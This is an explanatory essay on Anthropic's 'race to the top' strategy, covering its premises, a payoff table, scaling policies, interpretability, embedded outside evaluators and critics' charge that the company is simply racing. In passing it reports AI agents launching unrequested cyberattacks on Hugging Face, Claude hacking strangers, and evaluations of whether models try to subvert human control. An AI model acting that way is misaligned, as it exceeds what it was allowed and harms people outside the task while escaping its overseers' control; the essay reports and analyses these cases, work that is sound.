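# Anthropic's "race to the top" theory of change and its critics

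## Anthropic's argument for competing at the frontier

Anthropic is an American AI company that makes the Claude family of language models. Seven people left OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, and founded Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, as two of them recounted in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022). Dario Amodei became chief executive, and his sister Daniela became president. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it can make profits but is legally allowed to put a stated public mission ahead of them. It is also a frontier company, meaning it trains some of the most capable AI models in existence.

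Anthropic's founders are building advanced AI even though they think it could go catastrophically wrong. Dario Amodei explains this with a theory of change, an account of how an organisation's actions should produce the result it wants. He calls it a "race to the top", in which companies gain from better safety practice and so copy or outdo one another. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure pushes companies toward a race to the bottom, in which they cut safety because caution would put them behind competitors, but he claims that one well-placed company can counteract that pressure enough to make a difference.

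### Where the phrase comes from

Anthropic's founders disagreed with OpenAI's leadership before they adopted the slogan "race to the top." At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said that he and his colleagues had been among the first to see that models improve predictably with more computing power and data. They concluded that the technology would matter enormously and that OpenAI's leadership was not serious about building it well.

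At first they described a modest role for a separate company in addressing this. In the 2022 interview Amodei said that Anthropic needed large models for its research but should not race ahead, build models far bigger than anyone else's or stir up excitement about them. He said it should stay reasonably close to the state of the art, set a good example and encourage others to follow it.

A year later, Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) set out the research side of the case without using the phrase "race to the top". The essay explains at length why safety researchers need powerful models, but has very little on why a rival would care what they found. In *Anthropic*, a published reading note on the essay, independent researcher Andy Matuschak asked whether other labs would take any notice of Anthropic's safety work, and why. He also complained that the essay never discussed incentives,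 although founders, funders and staff would all face strong ones to accelerate.

The "race to the top" fills that gap. In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), prepared for a Senate hearing on 25 July 2023, Amodei called the safety measures in Claude 2 a contribution to a "race to the top" on safety and hoped that they would "inspire others in the industry to raise the bar even further". Jack Clark, another co-founder and the company's policy chief, described the commercial half of the idea in different words. In *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 magazine profile, Clark says the company's essential bet is that "we will show in business that a safer technology makes more money".

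Amodei's fullest statement of the argument, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), describes three ways one company's conduct could lower the risk from everybody's models. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract the best people, which pushes other employers to match those practices. And detailed public analysis of the risks improves society's oversight of the industry. Only the second is really a race. A university or a charity could also publish techniques and warn the public, so the case for a company depends heavily on its influence over competitors.

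### The argument in five premises

Amodei has never published the argument as a numbered proof, but his statements and Anthropic's fit together roughly as follows.

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not Anthropic builds it. Amodei told the Senate that giving the technology up in the United States would hand its power to adversaries, and in November 2026 he still called a halt both infeasible and undesirable.
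2. Good safety research needs frontier models, so somebody who puts safety first has to have them.
3. A leading company has more influence than a trailing one over what the rest of the industry does.
4. Talent, customers, the press and eventually the law reward visible caution. On the law, Amodei's view in 2022 was that regulation works best when it formalises practices that companies and researchers have already found to be good ones.
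5. The good that Anthropic does by these means outweighs the speed that it adds to the field.

All five rest on the belief that AI could bring great benefits. Amodei thinks it could cure most major diseases, and he considers losing such gains a downside of not building it.

The second and third premises imply different positions in the race. A company that wants frontier models only for research can stay a little behind the leader, which is about where Amodei placed Anthropic in 2022, but one that wants influence should be in front. By November 2026 he was saying that the race to the top works to some extent from behind but works better for the leading company, because it can pull others upward more strongly. He acknowledged in the same passage that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He called this a real tension and said that Anthropic had made many mistakes in handling it, but that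 its track record vindicated the strategy overall.

That concession affects the fifth premise, on which the conclusion depends. Amodei's test is whether the overall risk from AI is lower than it would be if Anthropic had never existed. The first premise, that AI will arrive anyway, helps less here than it seems to, because the harm from competing is mostly that AI may arrive sooner. If Anthropic's presence brings dangerous systems forward by a year, the world loses a year of preparation even if the first premise is true. A company can have that effect without leading. The journalist Dylan Matthews, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Observations* (2023), compared the situation to soft drinks. Coca-Cola is comfortably ahead of Pepsi, but without Pepsi it would probably innovate more slowly and advertise less.

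### How hiring is supposed to pull rivals up

Amodei's example of the fourth premise comes from recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, which he labels X. When such a candidate accepts, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He reports that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media, and likens the effect to Adam Smith's invisible hand, since nobody has to coordinate it.

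The mechanism is plausible, because strong AI researchers are scarce and a company that loses one hears the reason directly. But the account is the chief executive's recollection. He doesn't specify X or name a rival, and a company that is "much more interested" in a practice has not necessarily adopted it. The pressure also applies only to practices that candidates can see and care about, and a company could respond by changing how it talks about X in interviews rather than changing X.

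The limit is sharper with customers. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, grants in *Don't rely on a race to the top* (2025) that unreliable models upset users, and that rivals have to hurry to match any company that finds a fix. This pressure applies to faults that customers notice and suffer from. But Amodei himself said in 2022 that AI has more market externalities than usual, meaning harms that fall on people outside the transaction. Buyers have little reason to pay extra for protection against harms that mostly fall on strangers, so Clark's bet looks safest for everyday reliability and weakest for the catastrophic risks that led the founders to start the company.

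Amodei denies outright that the race to the top is a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds the unsafe kind, though people often take it for one. The difference matters because a plan to finish first can excuse almost any amount of haste and fails if Anthropic comes second, whereas the race to the top could in principle succeed with Anthropic in fourth place, provided the others had adopted its practices. Amodei made this argument in 2023 about interpretability, the attempt to read what a model is computing from its internal workings. He said that once rivals were investing in it too, it would no longer matter who was better at it. The two strategies are still easy to confuse, because the third premise gives Anthropic a reason to be in front. They therefore involve much the same behaviour for most of the way, and an outsider watching the company train ever larger models cannot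 easily tell which one it is following.

### Does safety research need the newest models?

Anthropic's 2023 essay gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods, such as constitutional AI (training a model to follow a written set of principles), work only on large models. Researchers need to see how methods and properties change as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will have to come from large models.

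In the 2022 interview, Amodei gave addition as an example. A model with five billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) always failed to add numbers of two or three digits, while a model with a hundred billion got the sums right 70 or 80 percent of the time. Yet the standard measure of error, how well a model predicts the next word, had improved smoothly between those sizes. Someone studying only small models would not have seen the new ability, and a dangerous ability might appear in the same way.

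He made a bolder version of the point in September 2026. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn much more from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is part of why he now favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

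This both supports and complicates the second premise. In March 2023 Anthropic said that the need to do safety research on frontier models was a major reason it existed. If the frontier models of 2023 were bacteria, then access to them taught little about the risks that worried the founders most. Mowshowitz raised this difficulty the same year. For the argument to work, he wrote, useful research must require the newest models, and those models must already be advanced enough to make the research useful. These conditions are hard to meet together. He also doubted that the results would carry over, since techniques that work today may fail once a system is smarter than the people checking its output.

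A defender of Anthropic can answer that nobody knew in advance which generation of models would start to be informative, and that a company needs trained staff and working tools in place when that generation arrives. The 2023 essay does say that research is not enough without an organisation able to build the results quickly into real systems. This is a decent answer, but it changes the claim from one that the research needs these models now to one that it will need such models later and Anthropic must stay at the frontier until then.

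Some safety work never needed the largest models. Anthropic reported in its essay that interpretability had succeeded on small language models, including the discovery of a mechanism behind much of their ability to learn from examples in a prompt. It also planned to train dangerous traits such as deception into models too small to do harm. Amodei said in 2022 that academics could do part of the interpretability work, and that new safety methods might come from people with limited or no access to large models. But some interpretability work did require a large commercial model and full access to its internals. In May 2024, Anthropic announced that its researchers had found millions of features (combinations of artificial neurons that represent individual concepts) inside a version of Claude.

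Anthropic's argument depends mainly on whether research requires full access to models. In a footnote to the 2023 essay, Anthropic argued that sending queries to somebody else's model is not enough, because interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that changes how a model behaves) require an institution to develop models internally. But there are other ways to get more than query access. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with enough computing power can do all three kinds of research on it. Such a model may trail the frontier, which is a serious limitation for some questions but hardly matters for others. Amodei's September plan would also place outside evaluators inside AI companies with roughly an employee's access, to examine training processes as well as finished models. If this works, researchers could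 study the newest systems without working for the companies that make them.

A narrower premise survives, which is that some important safety research needs deep access to the newest models, so somebody has to build those models and be willing to grant that access. That developer does not obviously have to be a safety-minded company that also sells them. The reason for selling them is the cost of training. Amodei told Perrigo that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train and that he expected the cost to reach about $1 billion for models trained in 2024. At those prices, an organisation that insists on owning a frontier model will probably have to compete for customers and investors.

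### A two-company game

Amodei compared the choice he faced in 2022, when he decided not to release the first Claude, to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest end up worse off than if they had both cooperated. He told Perrigo that he wanted to change the conditions so that "there is no prisoner's dilemma".

A simple game with made-up payoffs shows what that would take. Two companies each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, they get 3 each, and if both are fast, they get 2 each. If only one is fast, it gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. The payoffs measure what the companies want, which may differ from what the public wants.

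With these payoffs, each company does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. So both go fast and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Now suppose there is also a bonus for being the only careful company, a penalty for being the only fast one, or both. Each is set at 1.5 in the table, but any size above 1 gives the same pattern. An outcome is stable if neither company would gain by switching alone.

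| Version | Both careful | Lone careful / lone fast | Both fast | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or penalty | 3 each | 1 / 4 | 2 each | Both fast |
| (a) Bonus for the only careful company | 3 each | 2.5 / 4 | 2 each | One careful, one fast |
| (b) Penalty on the only fast company | 3 each | 1 / 2.5 | 2 each | Both careful, or both fast |
| (c) Bonus and penalty | 3 each | 2.5 / 2.5 | 2 each | Both careful |

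In version (a), the bonus gives the careful company a profitable niche, so it stays careful. Its rival doesn't become more careful and still earns the most. In (b), two careful companies will both stay careful, but two fast ones will both stay fast, because the first to slow down would cut its payoff from 2 to 1. If the penalty is *c*, being careful is the better choice only if a company thinks the chance that its rival will be careful is above 1/*c*, which is two thirds when *c* is 1.5. In (c), Careful is the better choice whatever the other company does, so there is no longer a dilemma.

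Amodei is clearly aiming at (c). The recruiting story begins as (a), with Anthropic gaining staff because it alone does X. But each researcher Anthropic gains is one a rival loses, so the rival is also penalized. A bad reputation is another penalty. In 2023 Amodei said that most companies do not want to look like "the unsafe guys". (b) can lead to the same outcome if one company cares enough about its mission to be careful at a loss. Its rival is then the only fast company and does better by becoming careful too.

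Whether a bonus or penalty changes what companies do depends on its size. One of 0.5 changes the payoffs but still leaves both companies fast. An anecdote about recruiting can show the direction of a pressure but not its strength, which will also differ from company to company. A developer that hires from another pool, or whose customers do not care about safety, may face a penalty too small to notice. Adler's main objection is that pressure to be safer does not ensure that nobody acts unsafely. He adds that, to his knowledge, Anthropic has never claimed that the race to the top is sufficient.

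Amanda Askell, who later joined Anthropic, studied the same structure with Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They list five things that make cooperation between AI companies more likely: more trust that the others will cooperate, a larger gain when everyone does, a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone, a smaller prize for exploiting a company that cooperates, and a worse result when nobody cooperates. In the game, the bonus reduces the loss from cooperating alone, and the penalty reduces the prize for exploiting others. Reaching the good outcome in version (b) depends on trust, which is hard to build when companies cannot check one another's conduct. For that reason, they also recommend opening AI development to more oversight and correcting the mistaken belief that a race is unavoidable.

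The game leaves out acceleration. It starts with two companies already competing, so it doesn't show the effect of the second one's arrival. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, examines that effect with a mathematical model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI and each can gain ground by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can raise the chance of disaster, especially when taking risks matters more than skill in deciding who wins. Hostility between the teams can also raise it, as can, more surprisingly, better knowledge of one another's capabilities. But a newcomer in the model only competes. It doesn't publish safety techniques or draw recruits away from its rivals, so the model captures the harm in Anthropic's entry but none of the benefits Amodei expects from it.

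## Whether rival companies followed

If the race to the top works, rival companies should be adopting Anthropic's safety practices because Anthropic went first. That causal link is hard to establish. AI companies deal with the same governments, use the same outside evaluators and hire one another's staff, so several can adopt a practice for reasons that have little to do with Anthropic. A rival that copies an inexpensive practice also gives little evidence of what it will do when caution loses it customers.

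### Scaling policies

On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which uses if-then commitments to tie its safeguards to what its models can do. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, for instance in the biology needed to make weapons, Anthropic must adopt a stricter set of safeguards. Each set is called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 applied to the models of 2023. ASL-3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, adds stronger protection against model theft and filters that block dangerous requests and answers. The policy left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined. Early versions also included a pause commitment, a promise not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

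When Anthropic (2026) announced the policy's third version, it claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months" of the first. That is a fair description of OpenAI, which published its Preparedness Framework three months later, in December 2023, but a generous one of Google DeepMind, whose Frontier Safety Framework took eight months and came out in May 2024. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the research blog of the institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with such frameworks and write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

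Anthropic was the first company to publish a policy of this kind, but it did not invent the idea alone. Its 2023 announcement credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit evaluator now called METR, with originating the framework that inspired its policy. A week later, METR publicly argued for such policies in a post of its own. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would probably have heard the proposal even if Anthropic had ignored it.

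Governments also pressed companies to publish safety policies. Before hosting an AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish theirs, and OpenAI replied that it was already working on one for managing risks as its models improved. In May 2024, at a second summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before a third summit in February 2025. Google DeepMind had published its framework days before the Seoul meeting. In February 2025, METR listed eight companies with policies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The Seoul deadline explains the timing of those four companies' policies better than Anthropic's example does.

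Still, these causes are partly connected to Anthropic. The British government's list of good practices began with "responsible capability scaling", and officials can more easily ask for something that one company has already done. Anthropic's example probably hastened OpenAI's framework and gave governments a model. This is part of the influence Amodei hoped for, though much of it came through governments rather than competition for staff and customers.

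The frameworks that companies adopted were also fairly weak. In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria for identifying, analysing, reducing and governing risk, taken from safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. Nearly all the companies failed to quantify the risk they would tolerate or to name the capabilities at which they would pause development. The researchers also calculated that a company could score 52 percent just by combining the best practices already in use among the twelve. If companies had been competing strongly on safety, they would have been copying those practices from one another.

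A safety framework demands little of a company until a model crosses one of its thresholds. ASL-3's filters for biological weapons demand more, and Anthropic reports that some other companies have adopted similar ones. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic activated ASL-3, OpenAI began treating one of its products as highly capable in biology and applied the stricter safeguards that its own framework called for. These measures are better evidence that rivals followed than a published framework is, because filters take work to build and sometimes block legitimate users. But Anthropic describes the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, so the case does not show what companies would do if a safeguard were ruinous.

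### The retreat of February 2026

Anthropic faced that possibility in its own policy before any rival did. Version 3.0 of the RSP, a rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. The table is based on Williams and Freund's comparison of the old and new versions.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied halt to training and deployment if safeguards were not ready | No such commitment |
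| ASL-3 protections | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Security against theft by governments | Anthropic's own commitment | Recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that risks are acceptable, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | One higher threshold, and no promise of such a case |
| Public reporting | System cards describing models | Also a Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals |
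| Rivals' better safeguards | No promise to match them | A significant effort to match them, if the cost is comparable |

Anthropic assessed its own theory of change at the same time. It judged that the RSP had forced it to build better safeguards, encouraged other companies to adopt similar standards and informed early laws. But it said the capability thresholds had largely failed to create agreement about risk, because tests could not settle whether a model had crossed one. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not prove they were dangerous either. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that the highest levels of security looked impossible for one company to reach alone.

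Anthropic dropped the pause mainly because of competition. As Williams and Freund summarise it, Anthropic argued that if it stopped while others carried on, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Stopping alone would have made Anthropic the lone careful company in the two-company game. The race to the top needs one company to move first and accept some loss before the others follow, and Anthropic had now told its rivals that it would not be that company for the most expensive safeguards.

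Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise, and they have a good case. The company had called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. The policy had always included an escape clause, but the first version limited it to an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor rushing toward imminent global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version widened it to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct the widespread impression that the commitment to pause was binding.

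The timing of some changes adds to the suspicion. According to Anthropic's list of RSP versions (2026), the company narrowed the ASL-3 standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated it, so that the standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. On 10 February 2026, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's work, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. Neither change proves bad faith, but a commitment does little to constrain a company that can revise it when the time comes to meet it.

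Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts that its biggest change is moving away from an implied promise to pause. According to Williams and Freund, he defends the change by arguing that some of the old requirements are not currently achievable and that sufficient regulation does not look likely. The old requirements also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger very costly safeguards or even a halt. Version 3.0 separates what the company will do from what the industry should do, so Anthropic can report a danger without immediately having to stop.

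Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but then warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought that keeping the promise while planning to use the escape clause would have been worse than dropping it openly. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation. And they point out that Anthropic writes its own goals and largely judges its own progress.

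Outside reviewers have since done some of that grading, and they have been critical. In its original review, published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that the first Risk Report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August report, METR agreed that the risk from the mid-July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Companies rarely give critics this much material, so the Risk Reports are a real addition. They differ from a pause, though, because a reader who learns that a model is dangerous cannot stop Anthropic from using it.

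Anthropic has changed the policy several times since. Version 3.1 states that the company remains free to pause. Version 3.2 allows the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect a majority of its board. Version 3.3, the latest on the list Anthropic updated on 26 May 2026, took effect that day.

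Williams and Freund feared that rivals would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Some rivals had already loosened theirs. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted them. Two months later, OpenAI allowed itself to relax requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. Anthropic had widened its own escape clause before either change, so the two companies may have been following its example, although any company worried about falling behind could have come up with a similar clause on its own.

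There is little evidence that rivals have copied the Risk Reports. In March 2026, Williams and Freund knew of no other frontier company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. OpenAI now writes safety cases, which serve a similar purpose by making a structured argument that a system is safe enough. But California law requires regular reports on catastrophic risk, so a company has reasons to produce such documents whether or not Anthropic does.

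### Interpretability

Amodei's favourite example is interpretability. In a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that Anthropic had worked on it for years with no commercial use in mind, that this work attracted recruits, and that interpretability teams then appeared elsewhere. Interpretability could therefore well be the unnamed practice X in his later account of hiring.

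Chris Olah, the Anthropic co-founder most closely associated with interpretability, studied the insides of neural networks at Google and then led a team doing the same at OpenAI. OpenAI therefore had an interpretability team before Olah left to co-found Anthropic. Anthropic can fairly claim to have expanded the field and made it prominent, but it did not introduce its rivals to the subject.

Rival companies followed some of Anthropic's methods closely. Anthropic found its millions of features in Claude in May 2024 with sparse autoencoders, additional networks that break a model's internal activity into separate parts. The next month OpenAI published a similar analysis of GPT-4, and in July Google DeepMind released a large collection of sparse autoencoders for other researchers to use. The gaps are too short for the later projects to have started as responses to Anthropic's paper. All three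 companies were building on published research to which Anthropic had already contributed heavily, and the head of DeepMind's team, Neel Nanda, had previously worked with Olah at Anthropic, but ideas spread through publications and job changes in any science, whether or not there is a race.

In March 2025 Nanda's team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after finding that they did worse than much simpler classifiers at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team continued with other kinds of interpretability, so it was changing methods rather than withdrawing from safety work. The decision suggests that DeepMind was judging the research on its results. A team that mainly wanted to keep up with Anthropic's reputation would have had little reason to announce disappointing results from a technique so closely linked to Anthropic.

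Rivals may now invest in interpretability even without a race to the top. In November 2026 OpenAI arranged for Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, to place researchers inside OpenAI and study its models' internals. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the work includes debugging training runs and is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work, and he relays a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. A company will pay for a tool that helps it train better models whether or not a competitor has made the tool respectable. Interpretability is therefore relatively easy for rivals to adopt, and its adoption is weak evidence about what they will do when safety doesn't help the product.

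### Embedded evaluators

The most recent case has the clearest timing. On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the outside assessors in his pacing plan (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, called the commitment unilateral and urged governments to require it of other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge that day, promising "employee-like access", a phrase Amodei also used (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). The shared date and wording make it hard to read Altman's pledge as anything but a direct response.

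But Altman had other reasons to respond. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently carried out unrequested cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI badly needed to reassure people. Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Outside access was growing anyway. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information than earlier assessments had involved. Anthropic's pledge probably determined the wording and date of Altman's, but the cyberattacks made some such promise likely.

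Anthropic was also the first to act on the pledge. Within a week it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for this work. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and office space. Part of this work predates the pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says that METR's stay ran from 12 August to 29 October, and that METR took no payment and held about fifteen interviews with staff.

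METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, an unflattering finding for a company that was calling for a slower pace. But METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a sensible concern for anyone worried about a race. The redactions also leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Much of the arrangement's value comes from METR's right to publish its main conclusions about risk freely and to tell readers how far they rested on hidden evidence.

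OpenAI took two months to announce its version. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first assessors. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed, and will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.

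The access falls short of what Altman promised. The nonprofit Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six-week arrangement "is not comparable" to employee-level access. Transluce can examine at least one internal model but cannot publish results about it, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

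OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Anthropic had made the same point about standards in September. Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but he notes that it presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks OpenAI appears to be retreating to the weaker of the two commitments.

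OpenAI copied the promise within a day and part of the practice within two months. Hosting evaluators costs little for companies of this size, and Transluce, like METR at Anthropic, is working without payment. The greater drawback is that outsiders may see and report things the company would rather keep private. Both companies have limited this risk, OpenAI mainly by restricting what evaluators can see and whom they can talk to, and Anthropic by redacting what evaluators can publish.

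Because embedded evaluation lacks standards, a company can easily keep using the term while doing less of it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned in September that such programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access, resources or influence over decisions. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raised the more basic problem that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so even an evaluator with full access may have no clear claim to verify. Transluce plans to publish what access it requested for its pilot and what OpenAI refused, which will at least let readers compare the two. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed to aim for a broader assessment in early 2027.

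## The charge that Anthropic is simply racing

Outside evaluators can tell the public how fast Anthropic is moving, but they cannot slow it down. Some critics think Anthropic will never choose to slow down, because it can use the race to the top to justify, on safety grounds, everything an ambitious competitor would do anyway. A company that cared only about winning would also train ever larger models, sell them, take investors' money and try to stay ahead, so outsiders can learn little about Anthropic's motives from its conduct. The founders may not be able to tell what their own motives are either, because people more easily believe conclusions they profit from.

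Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic starts two races at once. A rival that sees a carefully tested and very capable Claude has reason to improve both its testing and its models, but customers pay much more readily for better models than for better testing.

The charge combines three claims that need different evidence: that Anthropic has sped up AI development, that even the highest safety standards in this race are inadequate, and that Anthropic will not stop when it should.

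Critics who blame Anthropic for accelerating AI usually start with what its founders did before the company existed. At OpenAI, Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and four of Anthropic's seven founders co-wrote the 2020 paper showing how predictably language models improve with scale. The critics say that Google, which had invented the underlying technology, did not commit to scaling it until ChatGPT alarmed its managers. If so, the founders helped to start the race that Anthropic treats as inevitable in its argument. That counts against their judgement, but most of this evidence concerns their work at OpenAI. Anthropic's own effect on the pace of AI development is harder to measure, though Amodei concedes that a company in the lead accelerates the field.

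The complaint about the "top" is technical. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. He adds that America's lead over China is far shorter than the slowdown required, so an international agreement is probably necessary. On this view, the result could be a disaster even if Anthropic is sincere and every company copies it perfectly. Amodei answers that he believes AI can be built safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

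Whether it really would stop is the claim on which the company's own record has most to offer.

### Early signs

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the public's attention, and Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats the decision as a costly signal, meaning an action that shows intent because someone without that intent would lose by taking it. A company interested only in market share would have had little reason to hold back a finished chatbot. But nobody knew at the time how much a chatbot would be worth, so Anthropic may have given up far more than it meant to.

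The following spring, however, Anthropic sought billions of dollars from investors and planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available, according to a pitch document that TechCrunch obtained. In the document, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Companies exaggerate in pitches, but Anthropic was describing the race to finish first that Amodei denies running.

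In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 and reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on many standard tests. Several people in the AI safety community said they had understood from the company's leaders that it would not push the frontier forward. Defenders replied that Anthropic had made no such promise in public, and that slightly beating a year-old model hardly moved the frontier when OpenAI was surely working on a better one. Outsiders can't settle the dispute because it depends on what was said in private conversations. Amodei's public aim of staying reasonably close to the state of the art was vague enough that both sides could be accurately reporting what they heard.

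### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The most useful argument about Anthropic's willingness to hold back took place in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, listed nine things the company had done in the previous year and asked what kind of company would do them. Amodei answered at length. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contains the exchange and a commentary on it.

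Four of Calvin's items concern the race directly. Anthropic had signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, set up a team to design its own chips and spent heavily on computing to speed up its own AI research. Claude, by Calvin's account, now led 26 percent of the company's AI development tasks. He also quoted Anthropic's remark, made after the White House Accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". His other items included the dropped pause commitment, the leaked draft bill and a second safety framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. He also cited a letter to Congress that attributed incidents in which Claude hacked strangers to a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back.

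Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the draft bill and the "second place" remark better. He defended the changes to its safety rules as necessary flexibility. He said the chips, the computing deals and the automated research were ordinary business that predated his September call for pacing. That may be true, but Calvin was objecting to the ordinary business of a frontier company. Amodei also wrote that many of the things Calvin criticised follow from the theory of change, because the race to the top is "hugely more effective" when the company practising it is at the frontier, a statement critics could quote to support the charge that Anthropic is simply racing.

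The problem that the remark about second place creates for Amodei goes beyond its wording. If a company that is behind cannot do safety work, Anthropic can never let a rival pass it, and only certain catastrophe would justify a long halt. Amodei's own position in November was milder. He said the race to the top works to some extent for a company that is behind.

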